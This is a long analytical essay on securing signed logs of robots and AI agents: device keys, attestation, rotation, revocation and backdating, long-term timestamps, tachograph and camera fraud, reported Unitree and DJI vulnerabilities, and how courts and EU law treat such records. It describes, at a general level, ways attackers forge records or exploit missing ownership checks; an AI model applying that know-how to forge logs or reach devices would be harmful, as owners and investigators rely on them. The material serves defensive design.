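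## Key management in deployed fleets

A signature on R17's log is evidence about R17 only if the verifier knows which key the robot held on the night of the accident. A company with thousands of robots has to keep a correct list of keys for ten years or more. During that time robots break down, change owners and go missing, and each event gives somebody a chance to sign logs as a robot that isn't theirs.

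### From the factory to the warehouse

R17's own chip should generate the robot's first key on the production line. The maker's certification authority then signs a certificate that binds the public half to the robot's serial number. The IEEE 802.1AR term for the result is "initial device identifier". It has to last as long as the robot, so its certificate normally has no real expiry date (the usual entry is the last second of the year 9999).

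The maker can impersonate its own product at this step. If it generates the keys, it can keep copies. Even if every chip makes its own key, an employee with access to the certification authority could certify a second key, stored on a laptop, under R17's serial number. A public log of factory certificates, like those for website certificates, would expose the duplicate to anyone who looked for it.

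IEEE 802.1AR also provides for a local identifier, which the operator issues after the purchase. R17 uses the maker's certificate to prove that it is genuine, then generates a new key for the company's work. The local key is better for signing the log because the company can replace or revoke it without the maker's help, and the maker cannot issue certificates in the company's name. However, the company can then certify a false R17, so the court's expert should ask for both certificates and for proof that both keys are in the same chip.

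### Enrolment with attestation

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, built an enrolment system for machines outside the data centre. The machines join a cluster run by Kubernetes, common software that manages programs across many computers. Enrolment works as follows:

1. An administrator registers the certificate that the TPM's manufacturer issued for the machine's chip, along with the approved values for its firmware and operating system.
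2. The machine starts, contacts a registration service, and answers a random challenge that only this chip can answer.
3. A controller confirms that the administrator registered this machine. It then creates credentials that carry only the permissions the machine needs.
4. The machine receives the credentials in encrypted form, with one part of the decryption key.
5. A verification service requests a TPM quote and compares it with the approved values. If they match, it sends the other part of the key.
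6. The machine decrypts the credentials and joins the cluster. The service keeps requesting quotes, and the controller withdraws the machine's permissions if one fails.

In fifty trials, a laptop took an average of 20.9 seconds to start and join, with about half of that time spent on attestation. When the researchers started the laptop with an unapproved operating-system kernel, the system detected this within seven seconds and released no credentials. It also withdrew the permissions of an enrolled machine that restarted with the wrong kernel.

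This procedure would work for a log-signing key if R17 generated the key pair in its TPM and sent out only the public half. Currently, the controller generates the pair in the cloud and sends it to R17, so whoever runs the controller could keep a copy and sign as R17.

The administrator still decides which software counts as trustworthy by setting the approved values, and Thijsman and colleagues assume that this person is honest. They also report that a newer kernel fails attestation if nobody has added it to the approved list. A company that updated its robots before updating the list could lock out the whole fleet. Cheap hardware can also make attestation unreliable. A Raspberry Pi, for example, has no unchangeable first-stage boot code, so a TPM plugged into one may receive its measurements from software that an intruder has already replaced.

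Enrolment also gives the cloud platform power over the robots. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, note that a platform's administrators, or anyone who breaks into an owner's account, can operate devices without permission. Their scheme requires the owner to authorise access and establishes a new session key at each attestation. Without such a safeguard, R17 could receive an order from a stolen account with the cloud side's genuine signature.

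### Rotation

Companies replace keys at intervals to limit how much a thief can sign with any one of them. Suppose R17 changes from key K₁ to key K₂ after record 8,000. It generates K₂ in its chip and writes the public key into record 8,001. It then signs the new head with K₁, to authorise the change, and with K₂, to prove that it holds the matching private key. Once a witness has the checkpoint and the company has certified K₂, R17 erases K₁. A verifier who trusts K₁ can use record 8,001 to verify K₂, and later key-change records to verify the keys that replace it.

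A thief with K₁ can also forge a record 8,001 that names a key on his own laptop. If his version reaches the witness first, the witness will treat the real R17 as the forger. The company can prevent this by certifying K₂ only after attestation shows that it is in R17's chip. R17 can also log a hash of K₂'s public key on the day it starts using K₁. A thief who has only K₁ cannot produce a key that matches this hash, but one who has extracted everything in the chip can.

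After a company rotates its signing keys, the old public keys have to remain available, because without them no one can check the logs signed before the rotation. In Sello, the protocol in which services sign receipts for an agent's actions, each new key gets its own identifier, and old keys stay listed so that earlier receipts can still be checked.

### Repair, resale, loss and retirement

| Event | Who can impersonate whom | Precaution |
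|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces the main board and its TPM | Whoever keeps the old board can sign as R17 | Revoke the old key and start a new log that quotes the old log's last head |
| The company sells R17 | The buyer can sign as the company's robot, and the company can command the buyer's robot if its account still works | Erase the local key, close the account, and enrol R17 again under the buyer |
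| Somebody steals R17 | The thief can sign as R17 without extracting the key | Revoke the key and record the time of the last confirmed contact |
| The company scraps R17 | A scrap dealer can sign as R17 | Write a closing record, erase the key, revoke it, and archive the certificates |

A repair can interrupt the sequence of keys, because a failed board cannot sign its replacement's key. The company and the workshop must then jointly vouch for the new key. A company could also stage a repair to hide a log, so the witness should receive notice of each replacement, including the old board's serial number, on the day it happens. After a serious accident, the old board should go to the investigator.

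Resale may depend on the maker. In the enrolment protocol RFC 8995, the maker's server signs a voucher that names the owner a device should accept. According to the standard, a maker could refuse a voucher to a second-hand buyer, or go out of business. In any case, the buyer should get a robot without the old log-signing key, and the seller should keep the old log, since a lawsuit over door 9 may begin after R17 is sold.

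### Keys on the cloud side

The cloud side needs a long-lived key to sign its log and many short-lived keys for the programs that run there. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, the most mature option for the short-lived keys. An issuing service checks a running program's properties and then gives it a certificate that soon expires. One agent may run as thousands of copies at the same time, and these certificates distinguish the copies. A certificate proves which program was running, but it can't prove what the program would do next.

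A thief can use a short-lived credential only briefly, but its short life also makes later verification harder. The certificate used for command 4411 may have expired before the ambulance arrived, so the log must preserve the certificate and proof of when the program used it.

Even with the long-lived key in a hardware security module, any administrator who can submit a hash to the module can sign as the cloud side. The most valuable key belongs to the authority that certifies the robots, because whoever controls it can certify a second R17 or a thousand robots that never existed. Companies usually keep this authority's root key offline and issue daily certificates with a subordinate key. If somebody steals the subordinate key, the company can replace it without visiting every robot.

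### Revocation and backdating

To revoke a key, the authority that certified it publishes a signed notice that verifiers should no longer rely on it. Verifiers either download a list of these notices or ask an online service about a single certificate. A robot without a connection can do neither, so it has to use the last list it stored and may accept commands signed with a revoked key until it reconnects.

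The harder problem for a log is deciding which existing signatures to trust after a key is revoked. Suppose an authority revokes a stolen key on 10 March. If verifiers accept every signature dated before then, the thief can backdate forgeries. If they reject everything the key ever signed, years of honest records become useless as evidence, and a company could disown its own records by reporting a theft. Someone other than the signer therefore has to supply the date of each signature.

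#### Sello's rule

Sello uses the time at which the transparency log added a receipt to its tree. A verifier rejects a receipt if

the key is on the revoked list, and t_log ≥ t_revoked

and ignores the time that the signer wrote in the receipt. Suppose a thief copied the key on 3 March. If he signs a receipt on 12 March and dates it 1 February, the log stamps it 12 March and the verifier rejects it. A genuine receipt that reached the log on 20 February remains valid. However, a forgery that reached the log on 5 March also passes, because the revocation came five days later.

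Figuera acknowledges this gap between theft and revocation, and considers the alternative, a new key for every call, burdensome. A verifier may also use a stored copy of the revocation list for up to 24 hours, so a revocation can take a day to have full effect. The paper presents the use of the log's time as new among transparency logs and agent receipts, but the principle is older. RFC 3161, the 2001 timestamp standard, already mentions using a timestamp to show that somebody signed a message before the certificate was revoked.

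Besides the revocation date, an ordinary revocation list can give the date on which the issuer knows or suspects the key was stolen. If a key was revoked on 10 March and the issuer dates the theft to 3 March, a verifier can treat everything that reached the log between those dates as contested. Those records may be genuine, but they need support from a second writer.

The second date can also be abused. After the accident, the logistics company could claim that its cloud key had been stolen the day before, to disown an order for door 9. An expert should treat the suspected date as one party's claim and ask for evidence of the theft. Recording each revocation in a witnessed log at least shows when the company first made the claim, so it can't later pretend it reported the theft before the accident.

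#### Records made offline before anyone knew of the theft

Suppose R17 works in a basement without a connection from Monday to Sunday. A thief copies its key on Wednesday, the company finds out and revokes the key on Friday, and R17 uploads its log on Sunday. Sello's rule, applied to robots, would give the following results.

| Records | Reached the log | Result under Sello's rule | What the evidence supports |
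|---|---|---|---|
| R17's own, from before Monday | Before Monday | Accept | Accept |
| R17's own, from Monday and Tuesday | Sunday | Reject | Intact, but nothing proves when R17 wrote them |
| The thief's, dated Monday | Thursday | Accept | Contested, because they arrived after the suspected theft |
| The thief's, dated Monday | Saturday | Reject | Reject |

The rule rejects two days of genuine records and accepts a forgery. It cannot do better with the signature and the log's time alone, since the thief could have produced R17's Monday records on Saturday. In this example the thief also reached the log first. R17's real history will conflict with the thief's version, which proves that two parties had the key but not which one is honest.

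The company should therefore keep the late records, log their arrival, and mark them as undated. Evidence from before Wednesday can then show that some of them were made before the theft. If another robot met R17 on Tuesday and uploaded the head of R17's log that evening, every record under that head existed before the theft. If R17 changed its MAC key after each record and erased the old one, a thief who broke in on Wednesday could not have made the earlier tags. The counter in R17's chip should match the real log, and the door controller may have its own entries. Records from Wednesday onwards need support from outside R17, since the thief could have signed any of them.

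Software can help by reporting whether a record is intact separately from whether its signer is trusted. A single "valid" or "invalid" result would hide the difference between an altered record and an unaltered one whose signer is in doubt. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents whose verifier can report a record as intact but not trusted. The verifier grades how far the signer's identity can be trusted, and it checks timestamps and revocation lists offline. The document presents no new experiments.

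### Signatures that must last ten years

A lawsuit over a 2026 accident might still need R17's log in 2036. By then the certificates may have expired, the certification authority may have closed, and the signature algorithm may be weak. RFC 4998, a standard from 2007 for long-term evidence, deals with this through renewed timestamps:

1. In 2026, an archive collects the log x, its certificates and the revocation lists of the day. It obtains a timestamp T₁ on their hash. One timestamp can cover many logs through a hash tree.
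2. Before the certificate or signature algorithm behind T₁ becomes unreliable, the archive obtains a second timestamp, T₂, which covers T₁.
3. If the hash function itself weakens, a new timestamp on the old hashes is not enough. The archive has to hash the original files and all the earlier timestamps again with a stronger function, and obtain T₃ on the result.

In 2036 a verifier checks T₃ with current methods. T₃ shows that T₂ existed while T₂'s algorithm was still sound, and T₂ shows the same for T₁. The sequence fails if the archive misses a renewal, because a forger could have made the older timestamp after its algorithm was broken. The third step also needs the original files, so a company that keeps only hashes cannot do it.

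The company has little reason to renew timestamps on evidence against itself, but renewal doesn't require any of the company's keys. The worker's lawyer can renew the timestamps with her own copy of the log and any timestamp authority.

#### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key for all the signature algorithms in common use today, including ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA. It would pose far less danger to hash functions such as SHA-256. Old signatures therefore keep their value if a timestamp with a quantum-resistant signature covers them before such a computer exists. The renewal procedure already does this, so nobody has to sign old records again.

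Governments have set or proposed dates for the change to quantum-resistant algorithms. NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would deprecate RSA with 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and disallow the three older algorithms after 2035. The US National Security Agency requires most new equipment for national security systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. An EU roadmap of June 2025 calls for high-risk systems to change by the end of 2030 and medium-risk ones by the end of 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set dates of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for all systems.

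A robot delivered in 2026 with a working life of twelve years will still be in service after all these dates. If its chip supports only ECDSA, the owner will have to replace the chip or sign in software, with a less protected key. The owner can use the old key to sign a record introducing the new one only while the old algorithm is sound, because afterwards anyone could forge that record.

Cloud software can change signature algorithms sooner than small devices can. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes a free package that already signs each agent action with ML-DSA-65. Its signatures are much larger, which makes them easier to store on a server than on a small device. Each signature carries an RFC 3161 timestamp. The package can sign actions offline and send them later, but an outside authority could date those actions only after the connection returned.

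### Tachographs: sound keys and deceived sensors

The longest experience with hardware-signed records of machines comes from European lorries and buses. Since May 2006, new heavy vehicles in the EU have needed a digital tachograph, which records when the vehicle moved and who drove it. The European Commission counted about six million drivers using tachographs when it proposed a reform in 2011.

The European Commission's research centre runs the European root authority, which certifies national authorities, and these certify the keys in tachographs and drivers' cards. In the current generation, the root key signs for 17 years, and its certificate remains valid for a little over 34 so that the police can still check old devices. Workshops need a special card to connect a new sensor. The card expires after at most a year, which limits how long a stolen card can be used.

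Tachograph fraud mostly bypasses key management. The tachograph detects movement through a sensor on the gearbox, and a driver who places a magnet next to some older sensors can make a moving lorry appear parked. The tachograph then signs a record of a rest period that never took place. Encrypting the link between the sensor and the tachograph doesn't prevent this, because the magnet interferes with the measurement itself.

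The EU responded by adding independent measurements. A 2009 regulation required newer equipment to check the sensor's readings against a second source of motion data and to resist or detect magnets. Devices in vehicles registered since June 2019 also record satellite positions, and a version introduced in August 2023 records border crossings. Operators had to replace older tachographs in lorries used for international traffic, in stages up to August 2025, because the changes required new hardware. Inspectors still find manipulated equipment. For R17, this experience suggests buying a second sensor for the door before a more expensive chip.

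### Cameras: revocation that nobody checks

Some cameras sign each picture under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Nikon introduced such a service for one model, the Z6III, on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September (Nikon, 2025).

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture taken on a camera without the signing function. He later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. The key never left the camera, but the camera's software submitted a false picture for signing, much as an intruder on R17 could submit a false door record.

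Nikon stopped issuing certificates and invalidated all those it had issued since the launch, so owners of authentic pictures also lost their proof. Trusted timestamps would not have helped them, because the fault had existed from the first day and no picture had been signed before it.

The revocation only partly worked. A camera deletes its certificate when it next connects to Nikon's cloud, so an owner who never connected it could keep signing. Common checking tools also did not check for revocation unless the user changed a setting. With that setting on, the forged pictures failed verification. Horshack asked the developers of one such tool to turn the check on by default, which Nikon could not do itself. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reports that the signing service was still disabled in August 2026, almost a year later.

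Other makers address weaknesses that remain even when the key is safe. Canon warns that its cameras take the date from an internal clock that may be wrong, and it has outside authorities add trusted timestamps. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a depth check to show that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a screen. This check serves the same purpose as the tachograph's second motion source.

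Google's Pixel 10 phones attach signed credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. The phone generates and stores the signing keys in its Titan M2 security chip (The Hacker News, 2025). A separate component in the main processor signs a timestamp when the user presses the shutter. Google says these timestamps work offline and keep a photo verifiable after its certificate expires.

Google (2025) uses each key and certificate for only one picture, to protect privacy. If a phone used the same key twice, somebody could connect a photo posted under a real name with one posted anonymously. This also limits the damage from a stolen key to one picture. But a flaw in the chip or the app would affect every picture, and an investigator who found one forgery could not use the certificates to trace others from the same phone.

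A robot fleet needs the opposite, since the purpose of R17's log is to connect its records. The offline clock is more useful, because if R17 had a timestamping component with its own key, a thief who copied only the log-signing key could not backdate records. The component would still be inside a robot that its owner can open, so it would not replace a witness. Google's posts are launch announcements and provide no evidence of how the system resists attack in use.

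### Robots: shared keys and missing ownership checks

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a Bluetooth attack that could take over two models of robot dog and two of humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. BeyondMachines reports that all the affected robots used the same encryption keys. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could therefore pose as an authorised user to all of them, and an infected robot could attack others nearby.

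The keys protected the set-up of the wireless connection and did not sign logs. But a log sealed with such a key would be worthless in court, because it could have come from any of these robots or from anyone who had read the keys after Makris posted them online in July. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Meanwhile, a British police force had begun testing one of the affected models.

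NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists a weakness in how Unitree protected firmware updates. As of 26 February 2026, the weakness appeared to affect all Unitree products. An attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update, and the robot would accept it. If the robot keeps a log, the altered update could replace the program that writes the log.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed a further attack on the G1 humanoid. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that each robot could supply its key in an encrypted form that only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. The cloud decrypted it for any logged-in account, without checking whether the account's holder owned the robot. Individual keys therefore gave little more protection than a shared one. Unitree added an ownership check between 1 July and 6 August and paid Laflamme $5,000. The faults in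 the robot's Bluetooth software are harder to repair. Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot with only two robots in one room.

The DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner, had a similar fault. In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own Romo with a games controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and obtain floor plans of strangers' homes.

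According to DroneXL (2026), he used the valid token of his own vacuum rather than a stolen key. The central message server checked that the token was genuine but not which devices it entitled him to reach, and in nine minutes he collected more than 100,000 messages. The connection's encryption worked properly throughout. Kumari, in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*, adds that he could reportedly control many of the machines as well as observe them.

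DJI fixed the main fault on its servers on 8 and 10 February, so customers didn't have to update anything. The first fix missed some servers, and thousands of vacuums were still reporting to Azdoufal after a spokesperson told The Verge that the problem was fixed. At least one other weakness remained open on 17 February. DJI later confirmed paying a reward to a researcher, and SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* says Azdoufal's reward was $30,000.

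Signed logs on the vacuums would not have exposed the intruder, because each vacuum would have recorded a command from DJI's genuine server in a log with a valid signature and an unbroken chain. Tracing the command to Azdoufal would have required the server to log which token requested it. The cloud side of R17's system should therefore record each command and the credential behind it.

### What case reports cannot show

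The camera and robot faults became public because someone experimented with a device and told others. Azdoufal was not looking for a fault when he found one. Such cases cannot be used to calculate how often key management fails, because they leave out fleets that nobody examined and failures that attackers kept secret. They also favour cheap and popular products. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. The long list of Unitree's faults is therefore weak evidence that its competitors do better.

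None of these reports describes anyone extracting a private key from a security chip in the field. Such thefts may be rare, easier methods may have made them unnecessary, or they may go undetected, because a forgery signed with an extracted key verifies like any other record. Roadside inspections partly address this problem for tachographs, but inspectors tend to stop vehicles they suspect, so the rate of fraud they find differs from the rate among all vehicles on the road.

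An operator could measure the problem in its fleet by having an independent technician inspect randomly chosen robots. The technician would compare each chip's counter with the last value the witness holds, confirm that the enrolled key is in the chip, and look for a second log under the same identity. If 300 robots showed no discrepancy, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the fleet, or 100 robots in a fleet of 10,000, had a discrepancy these tests can detect.

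## What courts, regulators and standards ask of such records

If the dispute over door 9 goes to trial, the judge must first decide whether to admit R17's log. Hash chains and signing chips rarely affect that decision. Courts admitted computer records for decades without either, and most of the new laws on AI logs don't mention them. The cryptography matters later, when the parties argue about how much the log proves.

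### Authentication in US courts

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that offers a record to authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. The threshold is low. An engineer's testimony that she copied the file from R17's disk would normally be enough to show that it is R17's log. A party can also describe the system that made the record and show that it "produces an accurate result".

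Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace the live witness. Rule 902(13) allows this for records generated by an electronic process, such as R17's log. Rule 902(14) allows it for data copied from a device. According to the drafters' note, people ordinarily check such copies by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

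The hash in Rule 902(14) covers a different period from the hashes in R17's chain. Suppose a specialist receives the robot's disk three days after the accident, hashes it, copies it and certifies that the copy's hash matches. The match proves that the copy is faithful to the disk as the specialist received it. The hashes would still match if the company had edited the log on the second day. A checkpoint that a witness received on the day of the accident would expose the edit, but neither rule requires one.

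A certificate also leaves open whether the record is true. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the chair of the committee that drafts these rules, stresses that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. The rule against hearsay probably won't help an opponent of AI output either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. If R17's log contains a false "door 7 opened" entry, the worker's lawyer will have to challenge it with other evidence, such as the door controller's log.

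### The proposed rules on AI evidence

The committee has spent three years considering whether to write separate rules for AI. Its proposed Rule 707 would require a party that offers AI output without an expert witness to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as the party would have to for an expert's opinion.

The first version, open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, covered all "machine-generated" evidence. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could burden routine material such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It wrote a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence.

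The new draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a committee hearing on 15 October, the invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

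Most of R17's log would probably fall outside Rule 707, because the rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The entry "Door 9 opened at 14:02:01" is a plain observation, but "Obstacle classified as a pallet, 97% confidence" is closer to an opinion, as is an AI-written analysis of the log that names the cause of the accident. For output like this, the committee's draft note says it expects judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. A well-kept log would help a party get an AI's conclusions admitted, although the draft does not prescribe any kind of log.

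The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. A party alleging fabrication would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The other party would then have to show that the item was more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text as well as images, so it could apply to a log that a language model invented, but not to one that somebody forged in a text editor. A checkpoint from an independent witness would be strong evidence of authenticity if the witness received it before anyone had a motive to forge the log. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, which partly explains why the committee is waiting.

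### What EU law presumes about a qualified ledger

EU Regulation 2024/1183, which amended the rules on electronic identification and trust services, gives electronic ledgers a special legal status. It defines an electronic ledger as a sequence of data records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their chronological order. A hash chain can fit that definition. A court may not reject a ledger solely because it is electronic or because it lacks "qualified" status.

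A qualified ledger gets more. Courts must presume that its records are intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order, so a party who disputes this has to produce evidence. To qualify, a ledger must:

- come from one or more qualified trust service providers, which national authorities supervise;
- establish where each record came from;
- ensure the records' unique chronological order;
- make any later change immediately detectable.

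To obtain this status, the logistics company would have to place its records, or at least its checkpoints, in a ledger that a qualified provider runs. Running a hash chain on its own servers is not enough. If the company only needs to prove that a log existed by a certain date, a qualified timestamp is simpler to obtain and carries its own presumption.

The presumption covers only the order of records in the ledger, not whether they are true or complete. Like an ordinary checkpoint, it therefore does not confirm R17's own statement that door 9 opened at 14:02:01.

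### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English law presumes much more, and the Post Office scandal shows the danger. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

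Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the Law Commission's recommendation. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, although Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults.

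In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had been capable of causing false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In that case a Fujitsu employee had told the court in a statement that controls guaranteed the integrity of the audit data from its origin to its delivery. The statement addressed the wrong problem, because audit data can be preserved intact and still contain a false balance. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

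Signed logs would have helped with only part of this. If branches and Fujitsu's staff had held separate keys, a remote change could not have passed as the branch's own entry. But a bug in Horizon would still have produced a false balance, and a valid signature might have given the court another reason to trust it.

In a paper for the Ministry of Justice, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues recommended that a party relying on computer records should first disclose the system's known errors and how it manages software changes. In the warehouse case, R17's maker would have to hand over its list of navigation faults along with the log. If two other customers had reported swapped door numbers, the list might help the worker more than any signature on the log.

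Between January and April 2025 the ministry ran a call for evidence on the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to distinguish evidence generated by software from routine digital material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The call for evidence did not change the law, and it would not cover the injured worker's compensation claim, which is a civil case.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

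Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems. The first, *Article 12* (European Commission), requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

Among high-risk systems, Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention hashes, signatures, witnesses or any other tamper evidence, so an ordinary text file that the operator can edit could satisfy its wording.

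Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement arguably extends to protecting logs from intruders, but it is a poor basis for requiring protection from the operator, who is not an unauthorised third party on its own servers.

Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs that it controls. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, it must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Neither has to keep logs that someone else controls or deposit logs with an outsider. If R17's maker stores the robot's log and the company stores only the cloud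 log, each is responsible for keeping only its own log, and the three articles don't require the two logs to match.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the three articles. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The EU delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

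Another provision will keep many systems outside the rules for longer. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling more units of it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For software agents, this exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

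#### Why the three articles may not reach R17

The same regulation moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 no longer apply directly to a robot such as R17. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and the provider's duty to keep logs under Article 19. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

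The list of provisions that the Commission must reflect does not include Article 26. The maker will therefore have a duty to keep logs, but the logistics company may have none under this route, even though it runs the cloud side and would gain the most from losing the record of the command for door 9. National law or the company's contract with the maker could still impose such a duty.

The planning agent in the cloud needs a separate assessment. If it also assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour, it falls under the employment uses in Annex III, and from December 2027 the company has to keep its logs. If it only directs robots, it may still count as a safety component. The amended Act excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency from that category, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that can send a robot through the wrong door seems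 to meet that test, though its provider will probably argue that R17's own safety controls should have prevented the injury.

### Software changes, defects and disclosure

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer than the AI Act to requiring evidence of tampering. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. It must also be able to report which safety-related software is installed. If a technician loaded a new map onto R17 the day before the accident, a compliant robot should have a record of it. The duty does not cover ordinary actions such as opening a door.

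The log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. For safety systems whose behaviour evolves through learning, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. Both duties exist only to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so the worker's lawyer cannot rely on them to demand the data. The 2026 amendment leaves these duties in place.

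The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives the lawyer a better route. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If R17 reached the market before then, the 1985 directive governs the case.

Under the new directive, an injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help with each step. Once the worker has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. It can also require that evidence to be accessible and understandable, which matters for a log of 10,000 encoded records. Disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

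The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the worker shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- or the worker shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If a robot opens door 9 after an order for door 7, that alone may meet the last condition. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, and a witnessed log would be one of its best ways to do so. This directive may therefore give a careful maker more reason to seal its logs than the AI Act, which never mentions sealing.

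The directive leaves two gaps. Its duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not cover a log that the maker lawfully deleted after the retention period. The directive also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does not cover the logistics company, which holds the cloud log but only uses the robot.

| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | Period | Who can demand it |
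|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | At least six months | Authorities |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Logs under its control | At least six months | Authorities |
| Machinery Regulation | Maker | Interventions and safety-software versions | Five years after upload | Authorities |
| Machinery Regulation | Maker | Safety-related decisions of learning systems | One year | Authorities |
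| Product Liability Directive | Defendant in a lawsuit | Relevant evidence it has | No duty to retain | The injured person, through a court |

Under the directive, injured people normally have three years to sue from when they knew of the damage, the defect and who was liable, and the right usually expires ten years after the product reached the market. Logs kept for six months can therefore be gone long before a claim arrives. In US federal courts, a party must preserve electronic records once it anticipates a lawsuit, but a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. The European presumption for failing to disclose evidence requires no finding of intent, which would have mattered in a case like the Florida crash.

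### Standards and drafts

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and those for logging have been slow to arrive. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, became a draft international standard in 2025. It describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

A company that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act, but only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The EU also lets machinery makers rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery-specific ones exist. The final text on logging could therefore determine whether the logs of R17's successors must be tamper-evident.

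The clearest requirement for tamper evidence is in AIMS, a draft on the identity of AI agents that the IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted. Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", and adds that a MUST in such a draft binds only those who choose to implement the draft and creates no legal duty.

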